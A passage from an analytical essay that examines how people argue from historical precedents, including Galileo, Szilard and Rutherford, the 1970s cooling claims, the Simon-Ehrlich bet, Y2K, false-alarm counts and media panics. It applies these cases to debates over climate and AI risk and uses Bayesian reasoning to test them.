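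Marshall and Warren had a much shorter wait. Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and the two men reported their findings in *The Lancet* in 1983 and 1984. Sceptics replied that the bacteria might be settling in tissue that was already damaged. Most infected people never developed an ulcer, and drugs that reduced stomach acid healed ulcers without clearing the infection. Popular accounts emphasise that Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, now named *Helicobacter pylori*, in 1984. He developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so the experiment could not show that the bacteria caused ulcers. Controlled trials answered the sceptics by showing that ulcers rarely came back once antibiotics had cleared the infection. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Ten years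 is not long for a claim that needed several trials with lengthy follow-up, and it is hard to call this suppression.

In all of these disputes, new evidence changed expert opinion, usually by answering an objection that critics had already raised. Someone who cites these cases in support of their own idea should be able to name the main objection to it and the evidence that answers that objection.

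### How each side chooses its precedent

Opponents and defenders of climate science have both claimed Galileo. An Australian group that calls global warming a fabrication named itself the Galileo Movement. Skeptical Science's *Contrasting climate denial with evidence-based Galileo* calls the comparison "exactly backwards" and likens climate scientists to Galileo instead. It argues that religious authorities, not other scientists, suppressed Galileo, and that his critics relied on Aristotle and the Bible.

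The article's account is right about who put Galileo on trial, but it leaves out Brahe, Riccioli and the size of the stars. It therefore repeats the error it sets out to correct, by presenting one side as having evidence and the other as having only belief. The same article makes a much better argument for believing in global warming, one that doesn't depend on whether Galileo was right. Svante Arrhenius predicted warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, and Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that it had begun. Other scientists found their calculations too simple. From the 1950s, researchers answered the objections one at a time. Computer calculations showed that additional carbon dioxide would block more heat, measurements showed that the oceans could not absorb the gas quickly, and instruments recorded its rise in the air.

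In April 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa compared scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS to persecuted heretics. He defended them in a letter to other world leaders, saying that in an earlier age they would have been burned at the stake. His government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people had died because of the delay.

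The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2014) wrote in *On arguing by analogy* that people choose precedents predictably. Those who trust climate science compare it to evolution or relativity, and its critics to believers in a flat Earth. Those who distrust it compare it to phrenology or Ptolemy's astronomy, and its critics to Galileo, Wegener or the discoverers of the ulcer bacterium. The comparison therefore shows only what the speaker already thinks of climate science and is not evidence about the climate. Schmidt allowed one good use for such cases, which is to refute a general claim. For example, the claim that a scientific consensus is never wrong is refuted by the geologists of 1930, most of whom rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift.

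### How often a rejected claim is true

The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. We can express his point as a calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has counted the real ones.

Suppose that people put 1,000 unorthodox claims to the experts in some field, and that 10 of the claims are true. The experts are fairly poor at recognising a new truth and reject half of the true claims, which makes 5. They also reject 95 percent of the 990 false claims, or about 940. Of some 945 rejected claims, 5 are true. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

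P(true | rejected) = P(rejected | true) × P(true) ÷ P(rejected)

= (0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.005

So a rejected claim has about a 0.5 percent chance of being true, down from 1 percent before the experts gave their opinion. Their rejection cuts the chance by nearly half, even though they wrongly reject half of all true claims.

The Galileo argument rests on the wrong probability. A list of great discoveries that experts first dismissed is evidence about P(rejected | true), how often experts reject what is true. Someone defending a rejected claim needs P(true | rejected), how often rejected claims are true. Estimating that requires also counting the claims that stayed rejected, such as perpetual-motion machines and worthless cancer cures, which hardly anyone remembers. Choosing Galileo, Semmelweis, Wegener and Marshall because they turned out to be right is selection on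 the outcome, so adding more such cases cannot supply the missing base rate.

Other assumptions give other answers.

| True claims per 1,000 | Share of true claims rejected | Share of false claims rejected | Chance that a rejected claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 50% | 95% | 11.6% |

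Experts' rejection of a claim is evidence against it only if they reject false claims more often than true ones. If they reject 95 percent of both, the chance that a rejected claim is true remains 1 percent. Something close to this happens when experts dismiss a claim without examining it, or when they are not free to accept it. After 1616, a Catholic astronomer's public rejection of Copernicus's theory was weak evidence against it, so Riccioli's measurements are better evidence than his conclusion.

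A critic who shows that the experts are biased has therefore shown only that their rejection should count for little, not that it counts in the claim's favour. It would count in the claim's favour only if experts rejected true claims more often than false ones. Even the perverse experts in the table reject every true claim, yet their rejection raises the chance that a claim is true only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. For a rejected claim to be as likely true as false, experts who reject 95 percent of true claims would also have to accept about 99 percent of false ones.

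Dissenters have a better case in the last row, where the claims come from competent researchers with data and perhaps 200 in 1,000 are true. Rejection still lowers the chance that a claim is true from 20 percent to about 12 percent, but that can easily be enough to justify a cheap experiment. This was true of Semmelweis's chlorinated lime, and arguably of antibiotics for ulcers. The evidence behind a rejection also changes over time. In 1983 few stomach specialists had looked for the bacterium. By 2000 researchers had been testing the link between HIV and AIDS for more than 15 years, so their rejection of the alternative was far more informative.

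### Discarded theories

Schmidt thought a broad consensus is overturned so rarely that people should presume it correct until they have very strong evidence against it. But he did not count cases, and some philosophers think the history of science suggests the opposite. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists have since abandoned, including phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release; caloric, a fluid once thought to be heat; and the ether that supposedly carried light. Laudan was arguing against the view that a theory's success shows it to be at least roughly true, and a handful of good counterexamples are enough to cast doubt on it.

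The more ambitious version, which philosophers call the pessimistic induction, predicts that scientists will probably abandon present theories because so many successful ones have proved false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Realism and Theory Change in Science*). This prediction requires a failure rate, which cannot be calculated from a list of failures alone. Mizrahi (2015), in *Historical Inductions*, accuses proponents of cherry-picking episodes that count against current science and ignoring those that count in its favour. Other philosophers object that Laudan's examples come from the distant past, although scientists have produced a large share of all theories more recently.

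To address this problem, Mizrahi sampled theories at random. He searched for the word "theory" in Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and in its companion to the history of modern science, then drew a random sample from the results. Scientists still accept most of the theories in that sample. Later, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he searched the JSTOR and Springer collections of academic publications and again found that the evidence did not fit the pessimists' view.

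Random sampling is the right idea, but a dictionary is a poor source for the sample. Editors of a dictionary of physics mainly include what a physics student needs today, so they had already left out failed theories before Mizrahi drew the sample. The companion to the history of science only partly makes up for this. The word "theory" is also an unreliable guide, because authors use it for both huge frameworks and small models, and each counts once in the sample. Above all, a theory that scientists accept now may still fail later. A chemist who took the same kind of sample in 1800 would have counted caloric as an accepted theory.

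So the overall rate remains unknown and may not be worth knowing. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues that the sweeping inference from past scientific errors to present ones contains a statistical error and undermines itself, but that narrower versions, such as one based on the poor reliability of much medical research, are more promising. Someone judging a new drug trial will find the record of similar trials a far more useful reference class than the failure of phlogiston theory.

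The pessimistic induction doesn't help the lone dissenter either, whether or not it is sound. If most theories turn out to be false, so do most unorthodox ones. Astronomers eventually gave up Galileo's theory of the tides as well as Brahe's system.

### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's idea

People who warn about advanced AI often cite an expert's mistake that seems to have lasted less than a day. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), in reply to colleagues who thought such dangers remote. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while waiting to cross a London street. Russell concluded that the insight that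 refutes an authoritative "impossible" may come only hours later. He added that none of this proves AI will end the world.

The surviving reports of what Rutherford said at the British Association's meeting in Leicester differ. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), published in *Nature* five days later, says he warned people who look for power in atomic transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The longer report in *The Times*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), shows that he was discussing a particular method, firing protons at atoms. He granted that one collision might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way". The version in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) limits the claim further, to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

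Within two days, a New Zealand newspaper had dropped these qualifications. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told readers that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography reports that Rutherford said at the same meeting that physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercial value and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said that, the newspapers were not solely to blame, because he had made a general forecast that turned out to be wrong.

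Rutherford was right about protons. By figures he gave in 1936, splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split one. With protons of one million electron volts each, an experimenter would therefore put in roughly six million times as much energy as came out.

Historians disagree about Rutherford's motives. John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford saw the possibility of a terrible weapon and deliberately played it down. Badash and colleagues report some evidence for this view. Around 1930, Rutherford privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But they also quote an earlier letter in which he assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". They think he was more likely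 irritated by wild newspaper stories. His colleagues disagreed about whether he was right. Three American scientists told the press that they agreed with him, while Ernest Lawrence, who had built a rival particle accelerator, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

Szilard's idea avoided the difficulty of hitting a nucleus with charged particles, because a neutron has no electric charge and a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The newspaper report that set him thinking may have helped, since it briefly mentioned neutrons as a way of transforming atoms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

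In 1933, however, Szilard had no such element. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on particles made of several neutrons, and nothing it described would have worked. He also tested indium, which failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January, saw at once what it meant and reversed his withdrawal. The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942.

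Szilard thought of an answer to Rutherford within hours, but it took five years to become plausible and nine to demonstrate. Until the end of 1938 a physicist could reasonably doubt Szilard's idea, and for a few weeks Szilard doubted it himself. Even so, nine years is a short time for a society to prepare for nuclear energy, and other eminent physicists misjudged the prospect too. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal of using nuclear energy seemed to grow more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The episode is good evidence that confident denials from the best experts are not guarantees and can prove wrong within a decade.

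Some retellings make the story neater by leaving out several years. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes straight from the street crossing in 1933 to a conversation in which Enrico Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with the word "Nuts!" and then put its probability at 10 percent. By Szilard's account, that conversation took place in 1939, after the discovery of fission, when the question was whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. The omission makes it look as if Szilard had known all along and Fermi had refused to see it.

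The website treats Fermi's doubt as a failure of intuition because chain reactions turned out to be possible. This is hindsight bias. Events with a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, so a single case cannot show that the estimate was bad. The physicist Isidor Rabi gave a better answer in the same conversation when he said that 10 percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". His point was about the stakes, so it would have been just as sound if uranium had released no neutrons. The website also says this point has a limit, because a small enough chance of disaster is not worth worrying about.

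The story cannot show that a particular warning about AI is correct, because Szilard's was one of many forecasts about the atom. Badash and colleagues collected forecasts spanning more than three decades. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. Journalists calculated that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might set off a wave of disintegration and turn the whole Earth into helium. In the 1920s Millikan, a Nobel laureate, responded to such fears by saying that the creator had built "some foolproof elements" into nature. Although he was wrong about atomic energy in general, he was right that no experiment would blow up the planet.

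Someone in 1933 who believed every bold forecast that Rutherford dismissed would have been wrong most of the time. But even before anyone knew whether Szilard's idea was right, they could distinguish it from most of the others because it specified what physicists would have to find, an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn took a single afternoon to observe neutrons coming out of uranium.

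## Warnings remembered as false alarms

People who doubt a warning often reply that experts have raised such alarms before and nothing happened. In the 1970s scientists supposedly predicted an ice age, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected the world to run short of resources, and in 1999 governments prepared for computers to fail when 2000 began. Doubters infer that today's warning, about the climate or artificial intelligence, will prove false too.

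Like the Galileo argument, this one uses experts' past mistakes to cast doubt on experts today, but the mistakes are false alarms rather than wrongly dismissed ideas. A record of failed warnings can be a good reason to doubt a new one, but the popular examples are weak evidence of such a record. Climate scientists never agreed that the Earth was about to cool, Ehrlich's famous bet tested very little of what he had warned about, and nobody has established how much of the alarm over the millennium bug was unwarranted.

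### Global cooling in the 1970s

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008), Peterson, Connolley and Fleck examined the common story that climate scientists of the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming and switched to warming when the temperature rose. They checked it against scientific papers published from 1965 to 1979, searching the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR for terms such as "global cooling" and "global warming", then following up references in the papers they found. They kept the papers that dealt with the climate over the coming decades or century.

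They counted a paper as cooling or warming if it predicted that outcome or offered evidence for it. Neutral papers predicted no change, discussed both warming and cooling influences without saying which would prevail, or said that too little was known. They found 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral and 44 warming. By the end of 1983, other researchers had cited the cooling papers 325 times, the neutral ones 424 times and the warming ones 2,043 times.

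These totals hide a change, which appears when one splits the paper's list at the end of 1974.

| Published | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 1975–1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 |

Fewer than half of the papers from the first ten years pointed to warming. Someone in 1974 could fairly have said that climate scientists were undecided, but not that they agreed on cooling. By 1979 the balance clearly favored warming, and an expert panel of the US National Research Council estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

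Sorting the survey's papers took judgement, and nobody can repeat its search exactly because some papers were found by following references. Many papers on both sides made no forecast and only calculated what more dust or carbon dioxide would do. The count is therefore a better measure of what researchers were working on than of what they expected. But 24 leading climatologists polled in 1977 tended to expect slight warming. To defend the claim of a cooling consensus, a critic would have to find dozens of papers that the search missed.

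The story did grow out of real research. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. Geologists were also learning how changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of ice ages. In 1976, three of them forecast a trend towards glaciation over the next several thousand years, not counting human influence. In the most cited cooling paper, published in 1971, Rasool and Schneider calculated that four times as much dust and pollution in the air might trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws in the paper, and by 1975 Schneider himself had published work showing that it had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

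Later writers mostly cite the press instead of the research, above all a 1975 *Newsweek* article called "The Cooling World". But the press was divided too, and in the same year the *New York Times* ran one article saying that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting signs of warming. Some writers also cut their quotations short. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board as saying that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next glacial age. He left out the words that put that glacial age some 20,000 years away, and the next sentence, which said that human interference had possibly, or even probably, set the climate on a different path.

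People who cite this episode against climate science today are therefore wrong to treat it as a failed consensus, because there was no consensus. One prominent calculation was wrong, and its co-author helped correct it within four years.

### The bet on metal prices

Ehrlich, famous for his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, thought that a growing population would make resources scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would make them cheaper, and challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period, as Kirchner recounts in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*. Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and set the period at ten years from 29 September 1980. They bet on $200 worth of each metal, according to the data site Voronoi. Simon would pay Ehrlich any rise in the total price after inflation,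 and Ehrlich would pay Simon any fall.

In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The metals' average price had fallen by 36 percent in real terms, although the world had gained 850 million people, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. The payment is about 36 percent of $1,580, which bought roughly as much in 1990 as $1,000 had in 1980. The metals cost roughly the same in dollars as they had in 1980, while most other things had become much more expensive.

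Many people took the result as proof that innovation overcomes scarcity. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet with the same metals for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of these bets, and by a wide margin. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett was more favorable to Simon, finding that he would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century.

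Much of the difference comes from how researchers count the bets. Starting a new bet every year produces nearly a hundred, but each shares nine of its ten years with the next, so a single boom in metal prices gives Ehrlich a long run of wins. Using separate decades avoids the overlap but leaves only ten bets. The end date also matters, because metal prices rose steeply in the years before 2007. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) extends the comparison to 2015, and over that longer period Ehrlich wins only slightly more often than Simon.

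Emmett and Grabowski describe the bet as a short sale, a trade that makes money when a price falls. Simon in effect sold Ehrlich's metals in 1980, after a decade of high commodity prices, and bought them back in 1990. A short seller with the wrong theory can win through good timing, and one with the right theory can lose through bad timing. One ten-year bet is therefore too little evidence to tell skill from luck, especially when the same recession can push down the prices of all five metals.

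But the reruns do not show that the world was running out of metal. According to Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet*, the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet prices have barely changed. A price can rise in most ten-year periods and still end the century near where it began, if it falls faster than it rises. This long record is much better evidence for Simon's view than his win in the original bet, and it is strong evidence against the idea that rising use must soon make such metals scarce.

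The record supports Simon on goods that people own and trade. When copper becomes expensive, someone can profit by finding more ore, recycling scrap or using a substitute. Nobody earns a similar reward for removing carbon dioxide from the air unless a government creates one. People who cite the bet to dismiss warnings about the climate or the loss of species are applying its result to problems where that incentive may be missing.

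### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, organisations around the world checked and repaired their systems. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* puts the cost at $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists faults such as delayed health-insurance payments, double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption.

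A warning is self-defeating if it prompts people to prevent the harm, because it then looks mistaken. The Senate committee thought this had happened with Y2K, and judged that the $100 billion Americans had spent was justified. But January 2000 would have been just as quiet if most of the repairs had been unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that anyone who had recommended repairs could credit them for the lack of trouble. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at what happened to people who repaired little.

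Several countries and many small firms did little to prepare for Y2K. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported in September 1999 that the same Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and Eastern Europe had almost entirely ignored the problem. Surveys had suggested that many small businesses in the United States were not ready. None of these countries or businesses suffered notable failures. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should simply have fixed faults as they appeared.

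Defenders of the repairs have several replies:

- Italy did more than its critics say. The £1.6 million that its government supposedly spent covered only the running costs of the co-ordinating body, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.
- Software makers distributed corrected versions worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves (The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*).
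- Developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong (The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000)).
- Some countries made hurried repairs in the last two months of 1999, and others hid their problems. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

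The third reply may work for poor countries but not for Italy, where, as Quiggin says, computers were everywhere. The second reply is stronger. If Italian firms received corrected software from abroad, comparing Italy with the United States is like a drug trial in which the placebo group also takes some of the drug. Quiggin answers that if using other people's corrections worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That is a good argument against much of the checking that ordinary organisations did, but it cannot apply to everyone, because somebody had to write the corrections.

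Evidence from before January 2000 is useful because hindsight could not have affected it. Three weeks before the new year, Ross Anderson's *The Millennium Bug* (1999) reported on a survey of Cambridge University, where Anderson was a computer security researcher. The university's 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges treated patients, ran particle accelerators and housed thousands of students. Some systems, including a few burglar alarms and door controls, needed repair or replacement, but none of the bugs found would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. Anderson had expected worse. In July 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 percent and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20 percent.

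Other forecasts also looked too gloomy by then. Engineers had worried most about chips built into lifts, power stations and medical equipment, and had expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in late 1999 suggested that only 0.001 percent would. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that about a third of all failures would come during 1999, as organisations began to handle dates in 2000, but Quiggin notes that nobody reported a critical one. A large repair programme was therefore easier to defend in early 1998 than in the autumn of 1999.

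Anderson also described a system that did need repair. In 1986 he worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. A colleague realised that 180-day deposits would stop working 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The bank eventually spent a great deal of money fixing this, and could hardly have waited for the accounts to fail.

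Most plausibly, the Y2K warning prompted repairs that prevented failures in old central systems in places such as banks and government departments, but was largely a false alarm for small organisations and built-in chips. Nobody knows how the money spent on preparations was divided between the two groups, and Slate found in 2009 that nobody had studied whether it was well spent. Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

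The ozone layer is a clearer example of a self-defeating warning. Chemists worked out how chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and scientists have since measured a decline of these chemicals in the air and the first signs of ozone recovery. Anyone who says a precaution worked should be able to point to a similar chain of evidence. Critics of regulation have nevertheless listed ozone depletion as a false alarm.

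### Counting false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in health and environmental policy that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met this test: warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the 1976 vaccination programme against swine flu. The table gives their verdict on all 88.

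| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form carcinogens |
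| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Whether the MMR vaccine scare counts as a false alarm depends on the definition. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, so most people would call the warning a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense when measuring how often governments regulate needlessly, but a measure of how often warnings are wrong should include it.

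The unsettled cases matter even more, because strong evidence that something is harmless is hard to get. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that are probably not carcinogenic. A warning can therefore stay unsettled for decades without anyone finding harm. The same 88 cases yield very different rates depending on how one treats these groups.

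| Way of counting | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's definition | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only cases they judged either real or false | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Adding all alarms on which regulators never acted | 15 of 88 | 17% |
| Adding all unsettled cases as well | 47 of 88 | 53% |

The last two rows favor the critics too much. One of the alarms in the group without regulation concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Even so, the rows show that 5 percent is not a neutral summary of the list.

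Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the study often classed a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, it treated cautious assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of a real danger from dioxin. The list gives this objection some support, since it classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

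Even if every case were classified correctly, the study could not give the base rate of false alarms, because most of its 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. It measures how many of the critics' accusations hold up, and it usefully shows that many famous "scares" were not false alarms. It cannot support Hansen and Tickner's broader claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, because they counted neither all the warnings nor all the regulations. Needless regulation is also easy to miss, because people rarely notice when it keeps a product off the market.

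Acting on a false alarm may still have been a reasonable decision. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and when regulators required warning labels in 1977, they could not have known that later research would find the mechanism irrelevant to humans. The maize disease returned in 1971, as the US Department of Agriculture had expected, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

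People who want more precaution also have their own list of cases. Hansen and Tickner's study is a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, from 2001, contains only cases, such as asbestos, in which people ignored early warnings and harm followed. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no examples they considered suitable.

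The volume's cases were chosen by how they turned out, as were those in the critics' lists of scares. They are good evidence that governments can overlook a serious hazard for decades, and they help explain how. But citing asbestos to defend a warning about a new chemical is the same mistake as citing saccharin to dismiss it.

A fair count would start with a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could, for instance, take every chemical that a regulator flagged as a possible hazard in 1980 and check what scientists now think of each. They would still have to decide how to count the chemicals whose risks remain unsettled.

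### Panics over new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) places Preston's study in a long series of such alarms. In the eighteenth century people worried about addiction to novels. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for young people's misbehaviour, and later critics blamed television, video games and social media.

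Some people use this series to play down fears of AI. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen compared those fears to earlier panics over electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, but granted that a panic does not rule out a real problem. Future, a magazine from Andreessen's firm, had earlier retold Orben's account to explain why people overestimate how much screens harm young people. The comparison remains common in research on social media. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a 2025 study of British newspapers, likens current worries to earlier ones about "reading addiction" and "radio addiction".

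Orben's own argument is less reassuring, because her main complaint is that research comes too late to be of use. Her cycle, named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever, has four stages. First, a new technology spreads and people begin to fear for children or other vulnerable groups. Next, politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists then start almost from nothing, asking the same basic questions again, because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology. Finally, another technology arrives and attention moves to it before the scientists have produced evidence that could guide policy.

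In 2025 Orben and J. Nathan Matias applied a similar argument to AI in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge, they say that companies release generative AI to millions of people before completing basic safety tests, then use the lack of firm evidence to resist regulation. They propose public registers of harm and want governments to start testing remedies before researchers have proved the damage. Orben, who described the cycle, thus sees it as a reason to study new technologies faster, not to stop worrying about them.

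Her account also shows why the old panics are weak evidence that the fears were false. In the cases she describes, the worry ended because people moved on to the next technology, not because of research. Most of these episodes therefore resemble the unsettled cases in Hansen and Tickner's list more than the false alarms. Familiarity may partly explain why the worry ended. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. That is a reason to be wary of alarm from people who have never used a technology, but people can also be comfortable with something harmful, as they were with asbestos.

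The relevance of past media panics to AI depends on the warning. They are a reasonable reference class for the claim that chatbots harm children's development, since the fears and the research methods are similar. They are a poor reference class for the claim that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks, or that very capable systems could escape human control, because a comic book, unlike AI, cannot write software or carry out a plan. This difference is critical in Bartha's sense because it concerns the cause of the predicted harm.

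Having survived earlier technologies is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose people feared that 20 past technologies would ruin society and none did. If each had an independent 14 percent chance of doing so, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none would. By the same standard, even 100 technologies without a disaster would be compatible with a 3 percent risk from each. The record is weaker evidence still against a warning of human extinction, since nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

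The claim that AI is different needs support, because people have said the same of earlier technologies. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, thought radio worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Radio did enter the home in a new way, but that did not show that it harmed the children who listened. Someone who says that AI is different has to identify the new power, show that AI systems have it or are likely to gain it, and explain how it would lead to the predicted harm.

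## Technological races: the German bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap

Governments often speed up work on a technology because they believe a rival is ahead. People who want them to hurry invoke the wartime race against Germany for the atomic bomb, or Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. People who want restraint reply that Germany was not building a bomb, and that the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in long-range missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s, did not exist. The second group is mostly right about what happened. It is harder to say whether the governments of the time made a mistake, because that depends on what they could have known and when.

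### The race against Germany

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, feared that Germany would be first to turn it into a bomb. With Szilard's help, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August, and the American government began to fund a little research. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October 1941, and the Army formally established the Manhattan Project in August 1942.

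The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and the German army had gathered physicists into a uranium project in September 1939. The Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was the project's leading thinker. HistoryNet notes that the Germans also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which one kind of reactor uses, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it.

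Yet Germany never attempted a bomb on the scale required. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that a German bomb programme was "never started". In December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, German researchers were ordered to stop work that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The army then handed the uranium project to a civilian research council. A long army report of February 1942 praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters described no work on plutonium and almost none on how a bomb would function. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that a bomb was out of reach and backed the V-2 rocket instead. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 and an estimated 10 million on nuclear research during the war.

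The historian Mark Walker thinks that whether the German physicists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, they did as much as they could with the materials they had, but the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort. Popp and colleagues disagree that the physicists did as much as they could. As far as anyone can tell, the physicists never worked out how a bomb would explode, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Britain within a few days in 1940. The disagreement hardly matters to the question of whether there was a race, since both sides agree that Germany had no industrial programme.

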